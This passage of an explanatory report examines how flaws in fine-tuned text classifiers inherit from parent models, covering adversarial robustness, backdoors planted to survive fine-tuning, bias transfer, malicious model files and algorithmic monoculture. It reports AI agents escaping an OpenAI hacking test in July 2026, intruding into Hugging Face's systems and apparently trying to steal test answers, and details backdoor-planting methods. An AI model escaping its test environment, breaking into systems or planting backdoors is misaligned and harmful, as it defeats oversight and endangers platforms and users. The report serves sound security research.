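Research on image classifiers makes the training explanation plausible. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on slightly altered images throughout fine-tuning. For one set of everyday objects, accuracy on the altered images rose to about 25% after 400 small updates and then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on ordinary images reached about 90%. All seven fine-tuning methods tested showed the same early rise and later decline. Altering pixels is very different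 from swapping words, so the numbers don't apply to text. But the results show that two derivatives of the same parent can differ in robustness simply because one developer trained for longer.

More fine-tuning doesn't always increase attack success. In another experiment, Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and tested it again on hate speech. The later training had reduced attack success from 31% to 22%, meaning that attacks changed a smaller share of the answers the classifier got right. It had also reduced accuracy from 78% to 70%.

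### Can retraining remove the weakness?

If classifiers inherit weaknesses through their parents' weights, changing those weights more should remove more of the weaknesses. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) tested attacks on classifiers built from public language models. They assumed the attacker could study the public model freely but send only a limited number of queries to the classifier built from it.

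Pal and Tople attacked a fake-news detector that they had built by fine-tuning BERT. They added sentences from a real news article to fake articles, which moved BERT's numerical summary of the text closer to that of real news. The detector's accuracy on the fake articles fell from 100% to 61%. They used the public version of BERT to work out the effect of the added sentences. This worked because they had fine-tuned the detector in very small steps, at a learning rate of 0.000001, so its summaries had hardly changed from those of the public version.

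They then retrained the encoder at a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times higher. They report that this made the attack harder because the detector's summaries no longer matched the public model's, but give no success rate for the attack on the retrained detector. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 92% to 70%. The new rate was a hundred times the one Hugging Face used for its SST-2 classifier, and it probably destroyed much of what BERT had learned in pre-training.

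Another attack in the same paper, shortening real news articles, reduced the detector's accuracy on them from about 90% to 12%. It worked for a different reason, an imbalance in the detector's own training data. In that data, 72% of the real articles but only 45% of the fake ones reached BERT's maximum length, so the detector learned to treat short articles as fake. BERT made this rule possible to learn by representing length, but the rule came from the detector's training data, so a detector with a different parent could well have learned it too.

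Pal and Tople also built fake-news detectors on GloVe, an older public set of word vectors. With the vectors frozen, a word-swapping attack switched the detectors' labels from real to fake on 75% of real articles, and from fake to real on 54% of fake ones. Fine-tuning the inherited vectors raised those figures to 89% and 71%, probably because the detectors came to rely more on particular words in the training articles.

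### Changing only a few weights

Many developers now use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the parent unchanged. LoRA, the best-known method, produces adapters. This approach preserves more of the parent, so it might also preserve more of its weaknesses, but it gives the derivative less freedom to pick up new flaws from a small dataset.

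Researchers disagree about whether LoRA and similar parameter-efficient methods make models more or less robust to altered text than full fine-tuning does. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More at Purdue University, which found that they make models more robust. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) argues the opposite, that these methods concentrate their changes more sharply and so make a model more sensitive to small alterations. Turbal and colleagues found that an earlier round of fine-tuning raised attack success by less than 1 point on average in the three models they trained with LoRA, but these were also the largest models in the study, so size could explain the small increase.

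Developers can also train a classifier on altered texts to help it resist them. Cohen and colleagues did this with small datasets and found that it improved accuracy much more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. On a set of banking questions, accuracy with LoRA rose by 23.6 points on clean text and by 17 to 19 points on text with deleted, replaced or swapped words. With full fine-tuning, the gains were about 1 point.

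LoRA training mostly made the classifier better at its task, since it helped more on clean text than on altered text. The drop in performance caused by an alteration grew by about 5 points. Training on misspelled words helped more specifically with altered text. In the word-pair test, it raised accuracy after a character deletion from 60.7% to 65.1%, recovering only about a sixth of the accuracy lost to the deletion, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

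### Newer encoders

Replacing an old encoder with a newer one doesn't remove the weakness either. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested a ModernBERT-based detector of AI-written text, trained on both original and altered texts. When the AI-written text had simple character changes, the detector ranked it as more suspicious than a human text about 99.8% of the time. With synonym swaps, this fell to 96.2%.

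Paraphrasing reduced detection far more. When set to flag no more than 1% of human texts by mistake, the detector caught only about 51% of the paraphrased AI texts. A company that moved from BERT to ModernBERT would therefore still need to test its classifier on paraphrased text, even if the classifier had already learned to handle typos.

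## Do planted faults and learned biases survive fine-tuning?

Both can survive fine-tuning, but planted faults have survived more often. In the best-known experiment, backdoors designed to outlast fine-tuning still worked on at least half of the texts containing the signal that activates them, and often on all of them. Social bias in a fine-tuned classifier depends mostly on the data its developer fine-tuned it on. The original model's biases matter mainly for subjects that this data doesn't cover.

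Malicious code in a model's files and takeovers of account names also affect people who download models, but they spread differently from planted faults and learned biases. There seems to be no public report of a backdoor in a widely used text classifier.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a fault in place

Fine-tuning corrects only the errors that a model makes on the training examples. If none of the examples contain a backdoor's signal, the backdoor causes no errors for the training to correct. *BadPre* (2021) points out that a developer who downloads a backdoored model doesn't have the texts that would expose the backdoor.

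BERT stores a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, so a rare token that never appears in the fine-tuning data keeps almost the same numbers. But fine-tuning changes the layers above, which all tokens share, and this can accidentally weaken a backdoor.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, describe this side effect with an approximation for one small step of fine-tuning:

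change in backdoor error ≈ −learning rate × (backdoor slope · task slope)

The backdoor error is high when the signal fails to produce the attacker's label. Each slope is a list of numbers, one per weight, each showing how the error changes as that weight increases. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose a model has two weights. For each weight, we multiply the slope of the fine-tuning error by the slope of the backdoor error, then add the two products. If the slopes are (0, 2) for the fine-tuning error and (3, 0) for the backdoor error, the sum is 0, and a fine-tuning step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If they are (1, 2) and (3, −2), the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so the backdoor error rises and the backdoor gets weaker. A higher learning rate makes the change larger.

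### Poisoned encoders

Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT that rare, meaningless letter pairs would trigger. They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on clean data, as an ordinary developer would. They tested it on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and on detecting offensive language and spam.

They measured the flip rate, which is the share of texts outside the attacker's chosen class that the classifier moves into it once the signal is present. For spam, that means junk mail labelled as legitimate. In some tests the attacker had the developer's exact fine-tuning data, and in others only a similar public dataset. These are the results for their most durable backdoor:

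| Task | Attacker's data | Flip rate | Flip rate, clean model | Score on ordinary texts | Score, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | exact | 100% | 4.2% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Sentiment | similar | 100% | 4.2% | 92.2 to 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Offensive language | exact | 100% | 7.3% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Offensive language | similar | 97% to 100% | 7.3% | 80.7 to 80.9 | 80.2 |
| Spam | exact | 57.8% | 0.4% | 98.8 | 99.0 |
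| Spam | similar | 60.5% | 0.4% | 68.8 | 99.0 |

Sentiment is scored by accuracy, and the other two tasks by a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The last row is a weak result for the attacker, because a developer would notice a spam filter that scored 69 instead of 99. Kurita and colleagues think spam was harder to attack because a planted signal has to outweigh the many obvious signs of junk mail, such as repeated offers of quick money.

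In another test, the signals were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. The flip rate was again 100%, and the classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary reviews. A company could in principle use such a backdoor to make a sentiment classifier favour its own name.

The flip rate fell when fine-tuning was more aggressive. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced it from 100% to 65% for sentiment. With both a higher learning rate and smaller batches, it was between 50% and 63% for sentiment and between 82% and 100% for offensive language. These settings also lowered the accuracy of a clean sentiment classifier by two points, and for spam the higher learning rate made training fail.

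Hugging Face trained its SST-2 sentiment classifier at half the lower learning rate used in this experiment. If other developers use similarly low rates, a backdoor probably has a better chance of surviving their fine-tuning.

The rates near 100% shouldn't be applied to accidental flaws, because the attacker designed these backdoors to last. A simpler backdoor had a flip rate of only 14.5% after fine-tuning in one sentiment test, although it reached 100% in the others.

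### Backdoors that carry over to many tasks

The attacker in Kurita and colleagues' experiment had to guess what the developer would use the encoder for. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, avoided this by tying the signal to the encoder's summary of the text instead of to a label. Any text with the signal gets nearly the same summary, so the final layer gives all such texts the same label, whether the task is sorting spam or finding hate speech.

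The attacker can't predict which label that will be, because it depends on how the developer trains the final layer. This uncertainty matters less for a classifier with two labels than for one with twenty. Shen and colleagues tested the method on 12 classification datasets and six families of encoder, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They also published a backdoored model on the Hub and reported it to Hugging Face, which confirmed the threat.

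Other researchers found that such backdoors don't always last. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) concludes that earlier attacks either became much less effective after fine-tuning or didn't work on every task, though researchers presenting a new attack have a reason to stress the weaknesses of older ones. In *LMSanitator* (2023), backdoors faded as the fine-tuning set grew, but they persisted with prompt-tuning, which leaves the parent's weights frozen. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred examples is therefore more likely to keep a parent's backdoor than one who uses 50,000.

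A backdoor can also disrupt tasks the attacker never had in mind. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, planted sentiment backdoors in four models, including BERT, with "Trump" as one of the signals. They then built classifiers for unrelated tasks on these models. One sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, films and plants. It labelled 6% of ordinary entries as animals, but 99.88% after the researchers replaced the first word of each entry with "Trump".

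Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the final layer, which makes a backdoor more likely to survive. The result also suggests that some backdoors would be easier to notice than their makers intended, since someone might well investigate a classifier that labels political news as being about animals.

### Recent tests on language models

The most recent experiments on persistence use text-generating models, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers built on BERT. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a backdoor designed to last still worked 99% to 100% of the time after further training on programming exercises and school mathematics.

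One variation did weaken it. The researchers updated all the weights of a small Qwen model on the new tasks without including any of the earlier sentiment data:

| Further training | Backdoor success | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 67% | 81% |
| New tasks plus clean sentiment data | 100% | 88% |

The backdoor weakened as the model forgot part of the sentiment task, and clean data restored both the skill and the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues' aggressive settings also lowered accuracy. *BadPre* also reports that longer fine-tuning made its attack less effective but generally lowered accuracy on clean text. So a developer can't count on ordinary training to remove a backdoor without damaging the classifier.

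*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked backdoors through two stages of training for AI agents. Fine-tuning on examples reduced attack success the most, but some attacks still worked after later reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

### Does social bias pass from parent to derivative?

Language models learn stereotypes from their pre-training text, and many researchers assumed that classifiers built on these models would inherit the stereotypes. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call this the bias transfer hypothesis. They tested it by changing the bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning and checking whether the bias of the finished classifier changed too.

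The researchers used two tasks. The first was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography, using over 400,000 biographies. The second was to find toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In this second task, classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay or Jewish people.

For occupations, the researchers measured RoBERTa's bias by how strongly it linked each job with "he" or "she". They measured the classifier's bias by comparing how often it recognised men and women in the same job after the pronouns were removed from their biographies. Reducing the first bias barely affected the second. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even when the researchers applied the correction at 50 times its normal strength,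 the classifier's pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

They also trained classifiers from random weights, which had no parent to inherit from. Qin and colleagues' attack experiment lacked a similar control. For occupations, the pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.93 with that of the pre-trained version, so nearly the same pattern appeared without inheritance. For toxic comments the correlation was 0.64, but this is weaker evidence because the classifier trained from scratch was only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for the pre-trained one.

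RoBERTa's bias did predict the classifier's bias to some extent, with correlations of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. But the same stereotypes appear in the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data, so the two can match even if one doesn't cause the other. Steed and colleagues separated their effects statistically:

| Task | Change | Associated change in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
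| Occupations | 10% more women's biographies in an occupation's fine-tuning data | women's recognition rate relative to men's rises 6.5% |
| Occupations | large reduction in RoBERTa's own bias | the same ratio rises 0.5% |
| Toxic comments | 10% more toxic mentions of a group in the fine-tuning data | false alarms rise 6.3% |
| Toxic comments | large increase in RoBERTa's negative associations with a group | false alarms rise 3.7% |

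For occupations, the parent hardly mattered. For toxic comments it had a noticeable effect, though still a smaller one than the fine-tuning data.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) repeated much of this design and also found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the bias in the finished classifier. Because the two studies are so similar, the second adds little evidence about other tasks, languages or kinds of bias.

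### Where the parent's bias shows through

Steed and colleagues found an exception when they deleted every comment mentioning the groups from the toxicity data. The pre-trained classifier kept almost the same pattern of biases (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), but the pattern disappeared in the classifier trained from random weights (0.09). The pre-trained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned this association from insults on the web.

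Backdoors behave similarly. Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles the kinds of text in the fine-tuning data, and the parent model's behaviour is more likely to remain on other text. An attacker chooses a rare trigger so that it won't appear in that data, whereas stereotypes about common occupations appear often.

The same principle might explain why the SST-2 sentiment classifier gives such different scores to "This film was filmed in France" and "This film was filmed in Afghanistan". Film reviews probably don't mention Afghanistan often, so fine-tuning would have done little to change an association DistilBERT already had.

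Some evidence points to stronger inheritance. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), which worked mainly with image classifiers, found that biases could persist even when the fine-tuning data didn't contain them. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with a method that reduces bias, then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model on another task without that method. Steed and colleagues cite this work as showing that the first step can reduce bias in the final classifier. If so, what a model learns in an earlier round of fine-tuning may carry over better than corrections made directly to a base encoder.

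Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias after Prompting* that earlier studies often used different measures of bias for the parent and the derivative, which could hide a real link. Using the same measure throughout, they found that gender bias before prompting and gender bias after it had a correlation of at least 0.94 in four large language models. A strong correlation is unsurprising here, because prompting gives a model instructions without changing its weights.

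Their comparison of base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions is more relevant. For the Mistral and Falcon models, gender bias before and after that training was correlated above 0.98, although the training reduced the bias somewhat. Instruction training covers many subjects and may include few examples about gender and occupations, unlike a dataset of 400,000 biographies. That could be why these models kept their biases while Steed and colleagues' classifiers mostly took theirs from the new data.

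### Malicious files

A model's folder can also contain malicious code, which can attack the computer that loads the model without changing the model's labels. Some older formats for storing weights can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and the instructions run when someone opens the file. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them.

In February 2024, the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on the Hub with malicious code in their files. One opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models with malicious code that the Hub's scanner had missed.

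Fine-tuning doesn't normally pass this code on. When a developer loads a malicious file, the code runs on the developer's computer, but saving the fine-tuned model writes only the weights to a new file. People who download the new file are then safe from that code, unless the attacker has used access to the developer's computer or account to tamper with that file too.

Exact copies are different because re-uploading the original file re-uploads the code too. Adapters can also expose people to it, because they need the parent's files.

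### Abandoned and imitated names

Programs usually request a model by its publisher's account name followed by the model name. If the publisher deletes the account and someone else registers that account name, the new owner can upload a different model at the same address. Programs that still use the address will then download the replacement.

In a test in September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned account names and showed that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues would serve its replacement models.

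Horwitz and colleagues found broken base-model tags that point to plenty of abandoned addresses. We can't tell from the tags how many of these addresses an attacker could take over, because a publisher can delete a model and keep the account.

An attacker can also upload a model under a name that looks familiar. In July 2023, the company Mithril Security altered a language model to give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it under a misspelling of the original publisher's name. Zhang and colleagues cite this demonstration, called PoisonGPT, as an example of how a tampered model could reach users.

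A takeover doesn't affect derivatives made before it, because they already have their own copy of the original weights. Anyone who fine-tunes the replacement starts from the attacker's weights, so the attacker could use a stolen name to distribute a backdoor that survives fine-tuning as other backdoors do.

### The July 2026 intrusion

An intruder who controlled the Hub could replace a popular model without a stolen name. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, but the company found no sign that they had changed any public model.

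The agents had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, their campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. They got in through datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run code, a weakness similar to the one malicious model files exploit.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or apps. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes its finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's answers,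 which would have given them little reason to alter a sentiment classifier.

The agents obtained credentials, reached some of Hugging Face's source code and gained permission to make changes, but the company found no unauthorised change in the software it released. These findings come from the company's own investigation, with help from outside specialists. People who downloaded a model before July 9 can partly check this themselves by comparing their copy with the current one.

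### Has anyone found a backdoor in a popular classifier?

None of the cases covered here appears to be a real attack that changed a classifier's labels. Researchers made the backdoored models described above, and the malicious files that JFrog and ReversingLabs reported attacked computers instead of changing labels.

This is only limited reassurance, because ordinary use would rarely reveal a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues' poisoned sentiment classifier was just 0.6 points less accurate than the clean one, a difference that could easily come from the random starting values of the final layer. A standard test set also wouldn't contain the trigger that activates the backdoor. By contrast, people found the SST-2 classifier's bias against Afghanistan by changing the country in a sentence and seeing the score change.

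## How much does reuse raise the stakes of one flaw?

When a popular classifier has a flaw, most of the risk probably comes from people who run that classifier unchanged. Its published derivatives add little risk because few people download them. A derivative used for an important job could be an exception, and so could companies' private derivatives, which outsiders can't count.

### Where downloaded models end up

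The best public evidence comes from the code-sharing site GitHub. A program that loads a model from the Hub usually imports a particular software library and then names the model, so researchers can search for both steps. *PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2024) found 28,575 projects with such code in July 2023 and could identify the models in 15,129 of them, 2,530 different models in total. In many of the other projects, the name isn't written in the code, for example because the user chooses the model in a settings file. The search also left out projects with fewer than five stars, GitHub's version of likes.

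Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, ran a similar search in mid-2025. They started with 239,586 candidate projects, kept the active and reasonably popular ones written mainly in Python, and confirmed that 4,067 of these used a total of 3,018 models. This is fewer projects than in the earlier study because the filters were stricter, so it doesn't mean that use has fallen. About one in 600 of the 1.8 million models then on the Hub had a confirmed user among these projects.

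These totals don't show how many projects use text classifiers. Language models made up 75.4% of the Hugging Face model reuse that Jiang and colleagues found, but that category also includes models that translate or generate text.

A project's code may name a model that does nothing for the project's users. Banyongrakkul and colleagues identified developers' reasons for 328 changes to the models in their projects, and 107 (33%) were about testing. In one project, developers added models to check that their software could split text in nine African languages into tokens. A flaw in one of those models might spoil a test without causing any customer's message to be mislabeled.

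*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular GitHub projects that use downloaded models for their main functions. Developers adapted the models far more often than they ran them unchanged. Many of these adapted versions may never appear on the Hub, so its lists of derivatives would miss them.

### When does a wrong label matter?

How serious an error is depends on how the classifier's label is used. The classifiers in this table come from the 2024 census and attack experiment. The effects are examples of what could happen, not recorded incidents.

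| Classifier | Downloads in the month | Possible effect of one wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| bert-base-multilingual-uncased-sentiment | 1,552,518 | A shop's summary of its product reviews is very slightly off |
| xlm-roberta-base-language-detection | 502,579 | A message goes to the wrong translator, who notices |
| finbert | 1,368,118 | Almost none in a summary of 10,000 articles, but possibly a bad trade if software acts on one headline |
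| distilroberta-finetuned-tweets-hate-speech | 275 | Abuse stays online, or a harmless post disappears |
| suicidal-electra | 1,338 | Someone in danger doesn't get help |

The two classifiers whose errors could be most serious have by far the fewest downloads. Other classifiers for the same jobs may be more popular, and a model with few downloads can still be heavily used. Even so, a list of the most downloaded models would be a poor guide to where errors do the most harm.

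If a company uses a classifier to screen prompts before they reach a chatbot, people who want to get past it can keep rewording a prompt until one version works. The classifier's average accuracy on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop them.

A developer can also use a classifier to decide which web pages go into a language model's training data. One wrong decision among millions hardly matters, but if the classifier consistently rejects pages written in a certain dialect, the language model may learn that dialect badly. The classifier's flaw would then affect the language model's users, even if they had never heard of the classifier.

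### Adding up the harm

The expected harm from a flaw in a parent model is a sum over the parent and all its derivatives:

expected harm = sum of (chance that the model has the flaw × number of texts that trigger it × cost per error)

Researchers have measured only some of the factors that determine how much reuse raises the stakes of a flaw. They have counted public derivatives, though incompletely, and estimated the chance that a derivative shares a weakness, but only for a few models and kinds of flaw. Download counts are a weak substitute for the number of texts classified, and none of the studies of the Hub or GitHub discussed here measures the harm per error.

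In an example with invented numbers, a parent classifier sorts product reviews, and its flaw causes errors that cost one cent each. The classifier has 137 derivatives, of which 136 are barely used and one sorts urgent complaints for a bank.

| Model | Chance of the flaw | Texts that trigger it in a month | Cost per error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 100% | 10,000 | $0.01 | $100 |
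| 136 derivatives together | 79% | 10 | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| The bank's derivative | 79% | 100 | $50 | $3,950 |

The bank's derivative accounts for almost all of the harm, although it handles 1% as many of these texts as the parent does. The number of derivatives matters very little in itself, but a parent with more of them is more likely to have one used for a job like this.

### The SST-2 classifier and its 137 derivatives

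Qin and colleagues reported a transfer rate of 78.57%, against a success rate of 58.24% on ordinary test texts. If both rates applied to the SST-2 classifier's 137 derivatives, a text that fooled the parent would fool about 108 of them, and an ordinary text would fool about 80:

137 × 0.7857 ≈ 108

137 × 0.5824 ≈ 80

The result changes a lot with the rate:

| Assumed rate | Where it comes from | Derivatives fooled |
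|---|---|---|
| 78.57% | texts that fooled the parent | 108 |
| 71.3% | the transfer rate in the paper's introduction | 98 |
| 58.24% | ordinary test texts | 80 |
| about 41% | rough estimate for texts that had *not* fooled the parent | 56 |
| 39.6% | altered texts passed between separately trained BERT-type classifiers | 54 |

The last rate comes from Yuan and colleagues' experiment on news articles. It may be the most relevant to an attacker who develops a text against the parent model and sends it unchanged to the derivatives, because Qin and colleagues may have developed new attacks for each derivative.

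None of the ten pairs in Qin and colleagues' experiment has the SST-2 classifier as its parent, so that classifier's derivatives could be much easier or harder to fool. The rates are also shares of texts, not of models. An average of 108 could mean that each text fools a different group of about 108 derivatives, or that 79% of the texts fool all 137 and the rest fool none. If the derivatives failed independently, a text would usually fool between 98 and 117 of them.

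The 137 SST-2 derivatives probably have few users compared with their parent. The ten derivatives in the attack experiment had between 64 and 2,583 downloads in a month, with an average of 497. If the 137 had the same average, they would have about 68,000 downloads in total, or 1% of the parent's 6.85 million. This estimate may be too high, because Qin and colleagues tested only models with at least 30 downloads.

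If downloads were proportional to use and every error did the same harm, the derivatives would add at most about 1% to the harm done by the parent. To match it, they would need roughly 100 times as much use or harm per download as the parent. Heavy use inside one company could make that difference, but there is no evidence in the public figures that such use is typical.

### When many classifiers fail together

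The formula gives the same total whether classifiers mislabel the same texts or different ones. That is reasonable for product reviews, where 100 wrong labels do about the same harm either way. For other uses, the harm also depends on whether the mistakes fall on the same texts.

Suppose five social networks each miss 10% of threatening messages. If their classifiers fail independently, the chance that all five miss a particular message is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all run the same classifier, the chance is one in ten. Each network makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with a shared classifier, the person receiving the threats may get no protection on any of the five.

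Using different classifiers can also increase the risk. A scammer who needs only one of the five networks to let a message through has a 41% chance of succeeding if the classifiers fail independently (1 − 0.9⁵), but only a 10% chance if they are identical.

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining applicant according to its ranking. Each firm can make its own ranking or use a more accurate one from an outside company. If both use the outside ranking, they choose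 from the same list.

Suppose there are three applicants, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking is the true order 50% of the time and random otherwise. The outside ranking is the true order 53.5% of the time and random otherwise. These numbers are made up to illustrate the theory. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

| The firm uses | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the outside ranking |
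|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.35 | 6.30 |
| The outside ranking | 6.49 | 6.34 |

Each firm does better with the outside ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it they get 6.34 each, slightly less than the 6.35 they would get if both used their own rankings. This is because the firm that chooses second has to take the shared ranking's second choice. If it used its own ranking, its first choice would often still be available, and may be a good applicant whom the other firm underrated.

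Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions that common ranking models meet, there is always a more accurate algorithm that produces this trap. But an algorithm that was accurate enough would leave both firms better off. The loss in the example is only about 0.3%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to gravely threaten overall welfare there.

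This result applies only when the users of an algorithm compete for the same thing. It could matter for classifiers that screen job applications, because employers compete for applicants, but not for two shops that each label their own reviews.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the more common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, and the choice of algorithms affects only which ten. But Hedden and Raghavan accept that this argument fails if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed mark.

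Many text classifiers are used with a fixed threshold. A social network can remove every post that scores above it, rather than a set number of posts. If several networks share a classifier that wrongly flags a harmless post, they can all remove that post, so Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture is weaker for content moderation than for hiring.

### Do shared parts cause shared errors?

Identical classifiers make identical mistakes, but two classifiers fine-tuned from the same parent may not. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared parts lead to shared failures. Their main measure is

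homogenization = share of people whom every classifier gets wrong / product of the classifiers' error rates

If three classifiers each misclassify 10% of people and their errors are independent, all three should misclassify the same person in about 0.1% of cases. If all three actually misclassify the same 2% of people, the measure is 20, because 2% is 20 times the expected rate.

In one test, the researchers used data about people's credit, jobs and health insurance to train classifiers for different questions, either on the same people or on separate random samples. Training on the same people generally led to more shared failures, though not in every case. Error rates were nearly identical in the two setups, so checking each classifier's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the difference.

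They then fine-tuned RoBERTa for four text tasks, including film reviews and hate speech. Shared failures were most common when they froze RoBERTa and trained only a new final layer. Full fine-tuning and BitFit both produced fewer, even though BitFit leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged. The number of unchanged weights is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour two derivatives share.

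This is weak evidence about inherited errors in text classifiers. Every classifier in the text experiment was built on RoBERTa, so there were none without it for comparison. Each task also used different texts, so the researchers could compare only how the classifiers treated texts grouped by gender, not whether they failed on the same sentence. Their image experiment did include classifiers trained from scratch, and these shared more failures than those with a common parent. The researchers suspect they picked up more of the quirks of the one collection of celebrity photos they were trained on.

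*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 large language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. Sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 points more agreement, and sharing a company with 6.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies.

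This measure wouldn't work for classifiers with only two labels, because two classifiers that got the same text wrong would always give the same answer. Researchers would instead need to check whether the classifiers fail on the same texts.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top 25% of applicants for the same job. If the firms' rankings were independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms shared one ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with one shared ranking but still far more than with independent rankings.

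Results like these depend on how independence between models is defined. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, but allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The same correction could shrink the 20-point gap in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

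But the correction can also hide real similarity. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, a type of classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict people's incomes. When the forests were compared only with one another, they didn't seem to share errors, because any case they all got wrong counted as a hard case. The similarity appeared once the researchers added other types of model to the comparison. Researchers who studied only classifiers built on BERT could likewise mistake a weakness inherited from BERT for difficulty in the texts.

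### How models differ from software libraries

Software developers have long dealt with a similar problem. Most programs use libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote, and a flaw in a popular library can affect all the programs that depend on it. Python projects usually list their libraries in a standard file, so a developer who hears about a flaw can check whether a project is affected.

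Developers keep much poorer records of models. In 59% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined, the models' names appeared only in the source code. Only 21% listed all their models in a settings or documentation file, and 12% specified a model's version. A project that doesn't specify a version may start using a changed model without its developers noticing, whether the change fixes a flaw or adds one.

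Models also tend to stay in a project. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared successive releases of 310 projects and found changes to libraries in 38.1% of cases and changes to models in 14.4%. This exaggerates the difference because it counts new versions of a library as changes but has no matching category for models. Removals are easier to compare. Over the whole period, 35.5% of the release histories included the removal of a library, but only 8.2% included the removal of a model or of one of the places where the code loads it. Part of that gap is probably because projects have more libraries than models to remove.

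Even when developers replace a model, they may not escape its weaknesses. In 37% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied, one model could be substituted for another, typically from the same family. DistilBERT, for example, is smaller and faster than BERT but was trained to imitate it.

Repairing a flaw in a parent model does not repair the derivatives already fine-tuned from it. A program that loads a library gets a repair when its developers install the new version, but a fine-tuned derivative has its own altered copy of the parent's weights. The flaw might survive fine-tuning, or fine-tuning might remove it without anyone knowing it was there.

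Qin and colleagues note that fine-tuning chains are much shorter than the supply chains of ordinary open-source software. A flaw in a library can reach a program through several other libraries, but most text classifiers are only one step from their known parent. Short chains make the parent easier to trace if the publisher has named it, and they limit how far a flaw in a finished classifier can spread.

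### What does an attacker need to know?

An attacker who wants to exploit an inherited weakness has to know or guess the parent model. A published derivative's model page may list its parent, but the attacker would have to guess the parent of a company's private classifier. The SST-2 classifier is the parent in 10.75% of the known cases in which one text classifier was fine-tuned from another, so that guess would be right about one time in nine. The ten most common parents together account for only 31% of cases.

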